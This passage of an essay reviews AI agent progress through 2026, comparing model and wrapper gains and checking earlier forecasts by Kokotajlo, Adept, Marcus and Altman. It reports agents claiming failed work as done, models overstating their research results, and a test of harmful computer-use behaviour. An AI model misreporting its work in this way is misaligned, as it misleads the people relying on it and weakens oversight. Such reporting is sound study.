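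Across all the models tested, 400 attempts finished with lost points, and in 349 of these the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time, so the simple retry formula from the earlier discussion of long tasks would overestimate how much retries help here.

*HarnessX*, published in June 2026, reports newer results on ReAct's two interactive tests, the household game ALFWorld and the online shop WebShop. GPT-5.4 solved 97.8% of the 134 household games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 bought a suitable product for 76.0% of 100 shopping requests. ReAct with PaLM had averaged 57% on ALFWorld and 40% on WebShop. The new figures are somewhat inflated because they count a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, and because the wrappers had been tuned on the same tasks.

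### Better models or better wrappers?

*HarnessX* tried to improve wrappers without changing the model inside them. The researchers first ran three models in a fixed wrapper, built from published prompts and tool definitions for each test. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the records of these runs and proposed changes to the prompts, tools, memory or control code. The system accepted a change only after it passed automatic checks, and the process repeated for up to 15 rounds. Each pair of figures below gives success with the original wrapper and in the best round.

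| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household game | 83.6% → 94.8% | 76.9% → 97.8% | 53.0% → 97.0% |
| WebShop, online shop | 60.0% → 76.0% | 55.0% → 73.0% | 36.0% → 49.0% |
| GAIA, practical questions | 73.8% → 83.5% | 73.8% → 73.8% | 20.3% → 37.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 76.4% → 87.3% | 45.5% → 63.6% | 23.6% → 41.8% |
| τ³-Bench, conversations under set rules | 89.6% → 95.0% | 76.2% → 90.7% | 93.5% → 94.6% |

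The average gain was 14.5 percentage points. This probably overestimates what a new wrapper would add on new tasks, because the researchers used the same tasks for tuning and scoring and reported the best round. Later changes could also lower scores. GPT-5.4's score on software repairs fell from 63.6% to 50.9% within two rounds of its peak.

Results with the original wrapper also show the effect of changing only the model. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with about nine billion weights, scored 45%, GPT-5.4 scored 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77%. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet added 31 points, about twice the average gain from tuning. Even with its best wrappers, Qwen averaged 64%, well below Sonnet with the original one. The ratio depends on the models chosen, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet differed by only 11 points.

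ALFWorld is an exception. With a tuned wrapper, the small Qwen model beat Sonnet's original score by 13 points. GPT-5.4's original score of 76.9% in two attempts is also oddly low for a model so much newer than PaLM. If every game were equally hard, that would mean only about 52% in one attempt, although the true figure could be higher. Four rounds of changes to the wrapper raised the score from 76.9% to 97.8%, so GPT-5.4 could evidently play the game, and the original wrapper had lowered its score.

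The wrapper can also greatly affect how well the strongest models perform. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the neutral wrapper that the test's organisers use for all models. OpenAI attributes its 99.9% figure to a wrapper with two changed settings, which it says do not specifically target the test.

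In other cases the choice affects cost more than success. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the best models' office scores rose by only two or three points, but each attempt cost a half to a third as much. In BrowseComp figures collected by R&D World (2026), using several agents helped about as much as using a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% with several agents, while the newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone.

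Both the model and the wrapper can also affect safety. OpenAI ran several models in one generic wrapper on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure score of 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. Adding an automatic review of actions to the wrapper lowered Sol's score to 4.3%, so on this test the review helped nearly as much as switching to Astra. These results call for some caution because OpenAI designed the test and sells both models.

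### Was a thin wrapper all that was missing?

The events of 2023 are strong evidence against this idea. AutoGPT used a much stronger model than GPT-3 and a fuller wrapper than ReAct's, but it still stalled. GPT-4 failed at about six out of seven WebArena tasks even though it had a working browser and clear goals.

The wrapper caused some of that failure. *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena scores from 15.0% to 35.5% for agents using GPT-4. The agent that scored 35.5% stored routines from earlier tasks and reused them. An agent using GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly later version, reached 45.7%, largely because it presented pages and commands in a simpler form. So a model from 2023 could do about three times as well as the first tests suggested. However, researchers had two years of practice on the same 812 tasks, and the best of these results was still far below the human score.

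Training supplied much of the rest, with little added complexity in the wrapper. The 17 tools in Artificial Analysis' office test mostly let a model look, click, type, scroll and switch between pages, which is nearly what WebGPT's commands did. The loop around them is much like the one in Tallinn's 2011 emails. The model changed most, and can now interpret a screenshot, keep track of a long history and often recover from mistakes.

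A direct test would put GPT-3 or PaLM into a wrapper from 2026. Qwen3.5-9B is the nearest substitute in *HarnessX*, since it has about a sixtieth of PaLM's weights and still solved 97% of the household games with a tuned wrapper. But Qwen had several more years of progress in training behind it and a wrapper written by a far more capable model, neither of which was available in 2022.

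## How the expectations of 2022 turned out

The importance of training would not have surprised Yao and colleagues, who ended the ReAct paper in October 2022 by suggesting that training on many tasks, combined with reinforcement learning, "could result in stronger agents". Habryka and others also predicted where such systems were heading, and enough time has passed to check these forecasts. Getting the direction right but the date wrong is a smaller error than getting the direction wrong.

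The ReAct forecast was about what "could" happen, which is hard to prove wrong. A fair test is whether agents trained by RL became clearly better than prompted ones, and by the end of 2025 they had. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of that year using RL on code that a program could check, especially for use in their own wrappers, Codex and Claude Code. In November, in his judgement, coding agents "went from often-work to mostly-work". That is one experienced user's opinion, but OpenAI's deep research had already provided evidence for the same conclusion.

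Yao and colleagues also expected a lot from "more human-written data", and this half of their forecast has proved less accurate. Much of the later training used the models' own attempts instead. The companies don't publish how many human demonstrations they still use, so outsiders can't tell how much those contributed.

RL also needed a good predictor to start from. In an October 2025 interview (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said he had once worked there on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages but was not built on a language model. Random clicking so rarely earned a reward that the agent had almost nothing to learn from, and he now thinks the project was "way too early".

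### Kokotajlo's five years

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way to 2026. He uses "bureaucracy" to mean a program that organises many calls to a model, roughly an elaborate wrapper.

| Year | His forecast for assistants and agents | What happened |
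|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The first libraries for "prompt programming" appear. People dream of telling an assistant "Buy me a USB stick", but little works. | LangChain came out in October. natbot could shop, unreliably. |
| 2023 | Excitement about assistants is "insane", and most of the apps don't work yet. | AutoGPT drew a lot of interest and usually stalled. |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but get "distracted". Excitement fades. | Agents stayed unreliable, but o1 made long reasoning work in September. Excitement did not fade. |
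| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts. Developers make models run longer before they answer. | Cicero had played at about that level in 2022. Reasoning models and deep research ran for minutes. |
| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." | Agents do a good deal of software and office work. Coding agents had caught on in 2025. |

The essay's dates for assistants were remarkably accurate. Its 2022 prediction was less bold than it looks, because Shameem had reported his attempt to buy AirPods with GPT-3 two months before the essay came out.

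Kokotajlo was wrong to expect that developers would get assistants to work by training language models on games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he called this "totally wrong" because developers had instead built training tasks from mathematics, coding and web research. He also played down Cicero, which he recalled as matching people only if they didn't know they were facing a machine. But Cicero usually won the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, even though the players knew.

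*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the essay's first three years, judging 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact figures don't mean much, but technical predictions seemed to do better than social ones. Kokotajlo's own view is similar. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about AI propaganda, had expected new chip factories too soon, and had slightly underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He also thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

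### The forecasts people remember

People still discuss Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it came true, while hardly anyone rereads the essays from 2021 that turned out wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before listing exceptions.

A small calculation shows how much this can distort things. Suppose fifty people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. One person's chance of getting eight or more right is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the fifty does so is:

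1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵⁰ ≈ 94%

Kokotajlo's success is weak evidence that people in 2021 could generally foresee what was coming, because we may have forgotten the forecasters who were wrong. But luck alone is a poor explanation of his record, since his predictions were far more specific than calling a coin toss.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, keeps a complete record of its predictions. Each edition makes about ten for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

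Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who registered forecasts. Their median answers were close on most benchmarks. Most of them already expected AI to advance very fast, but they predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

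### Adept's "few years from now"

Adept made four predictions alongside its ACT-1 videos in September 2022, all for "a few years from now". The end of 2025 and December 2026 are both reasonable dates to check them.

The boldest expectation, from Adept, was that "most interaction with computers will be done using natural language, not GUIs" (graphical interfaces with windows and buttons). Adept was right about the direction but too early. For the prediction to be correct, people would have to type or speak requests for more than half of what they do on a computer. That was not so at the end of 2025 and is very unlikely to be so now. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, but someone who uses a chatbot every week may still do nearly everything else by clicking. Graphical interfaces also have a new use, because agents can now operate them from screenshots.

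It also predicted that "beginners will become power users, no training required", which has turned out about half right. The best evidence for it comes from people who aren't beginners. By early 2026 Karpathy could take on programming that he once wouldn't have known enough to do, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Beginners can now get a spreadsheet or a small program by asking for one, much more dependably than in 2025. But agents often report flawed work as done, as Artificial Analysis' office tests showed, and beginners are the least likely to notice.

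The third prediction was that documentation "will be for models, not for people". Companies began writing documentation for models in 2023, with ChatGPT's plugins, and many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents. But people still read documentation too. Adept's claim that people would "never" again search forums for help was too strong.

The last expectation was "breakthroughs across all fields", with AI as a teammate. At the end of 2025, the clearest achievements were still in competitions. In July of that year, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that people had already solved.

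By December 2026 the prediction of an AI "teammate" had come true in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November, for example, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the set of links that connects a network with the least total weight. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by their own account, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and they checked, simplified and clarified them.

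Adept's claim about "all fields", which named drug design and engineering in particular, is harder to defend. Anthropic announced in September that its agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown, and that a scientist formerly at the University of Copenhagen considered it essentially the same as his team's unpublished finding.

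### A sceptic's forecasts

Gary Marcus, a scientist and a prominent critic of language models, made several predictions in 2022 that are specific enough to check. In June Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk's remark that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis set five tests, and an AI would have to pass at least three:

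- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI has very nearly passed the last of these, three years early. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed the agents, and the test calls for "arbitrary" proofs, but few proofs are harder than these two.

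The coding test remains open because it requires code that is "reliably" "bug-free", a much higher standard than useful code. The kitchen test looks furthest from being met, given how badly general models loaded a simulated dishwasher. Marcus could still win the bet, but the gap he called "giant" has since narrowed a great deal.

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, Gary Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The fourth, which bears directly on agents, was that the model's output would not be something "one can reliably hook up to downstream programs", such as a database or a virtual assistant.

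Marcus was right about GPT-4's reliability, as AutoGPT and WebArena showed, although function calling soon made it much easier to connect the model to other software. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that his seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the last still pending. He explained in *What to expect when you're expecting* that he had also republished them almost word for word, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5". The limit described in the fourth prediction did not last. Developers now routinely connect models to databases, browsers and code, and the best agents handle most ordinary office tasks.

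Gary Marcus's seventh prediction was that within a decade, maybe much less, AI would move from pure scaling towards combining language models with other techniques. In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he praised Claude Code as such a combination and stressed that it is "NOT a pure LLM". Its leaked source code had at its centre a 3,167-line file of pattern-matching rules, which he compared to classical symbolic AI.

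Marcus has a point, but every agent has a wrapper, so by this standard WebGPT was not a pure language model either. In 2022 he had asked for more than a wrapper. He wanted new architectures with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". Claude Code's rules surround the language model, and Willison gives much of the credit for its improvement to reinforcement learning. Marcus was right that larger models alone would not be enough, but Claude Code does little to support his view of what was missing.

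### The "year of agents"

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". His colleague Kevin Weil said ChatGPT would do tasks such as booking hotels and filling out paperwork. Altman wrote only that the change "may" happen, so his prediction cannot be strictly wrong. A reasonable test is whether companies give agents work they would otherwise give to employees, and whether this measurably changes what the companies produce.

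Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded a year later that "none of that ended up happening". He described ChatGPT's agent spending fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. In 2022, Adept had shown ACT-1 searching a similar site.

Willison (2025), in *2025*, reviewed the same year much more positively. He had predicted that agents would not happen, and now called himself half right. The assistant that does anything you ask had not appeared, but agents for coding and search were "extraordinarily useful". Newport was also impressed by coding agents, so the two disagreed more about whether success in one or two kinds of work was enough than about what the products could do.

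Sales figures support Willison's view. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February, was earning $1 billion a year by early December. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies' annualised revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year, though much of that came from chatbots. Spending on agents also doesn't show that the buyers produced more. By the end of 2025, agents had joined the workforce in programming, but there was little evidence that they had materially changed companies' output.

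Adoption also changed how closely people supervised agents. By default, most coding agents ask for approval before almost every action. Willison knows the risks of switching this off but routinely does so, and writes that an agent without it "feels like a completely different product". He cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning that people come to accept a danger because it hasn't hurt them yet. This is the pressure Gwern had described in 2016, but we can't tell how common it is from one developer's habits.

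Karpathy's October interview became the best-known argument against the "year of agents", a phrase he wanted to replace with "the decade of agents". He told Patel that he used Claude and Codex daily and found them "extremely impressive", so The Decoder was unfair to say in its headline that he had called agents useless. He thought they "just don't work" when compared with an employee or an intern, because they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer well enough and did not remember what people told them. He said that "it just feels like a decade to me", an estimate he based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

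Within months he had changed his mind about programming. Coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Computer use, another weakness on his list, also improved greatly within a year. Progress on memory is harder to judge, because a wrapper can save notes for a model that hasn't itself learned anything lasting. His ten-year forecast has nine years left, but a decade already looks too long for several of the problems he named.

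### Software and research in 2026

In February 2026 Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said on an earnings call that the company's best developers "have not written a single line of code since December". According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026), Spotify's engineers could ask Claude Code for a bug fix from their phones on the way to work. Söderström's remark is anecdotal, but later studies measured output.

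*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, released in July 2026, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It reported that the number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and that the firm reversed no larger a share of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Altman's forecast therefore came true for code roughly a year late, with a much smaller effect on finished products.

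Employment data are less clear. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Neither study separated the effects of agents from those of other uses of AI.

Agents have had more trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues,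 agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

These failures are surprising given the year's results in mathematics. One likely reason for the difference is that a proof checker immediately accepts or rejects each step, whereas model-training experiments are slow, expensive and noisy, and someone still has to judge whether the results are worthwhile.
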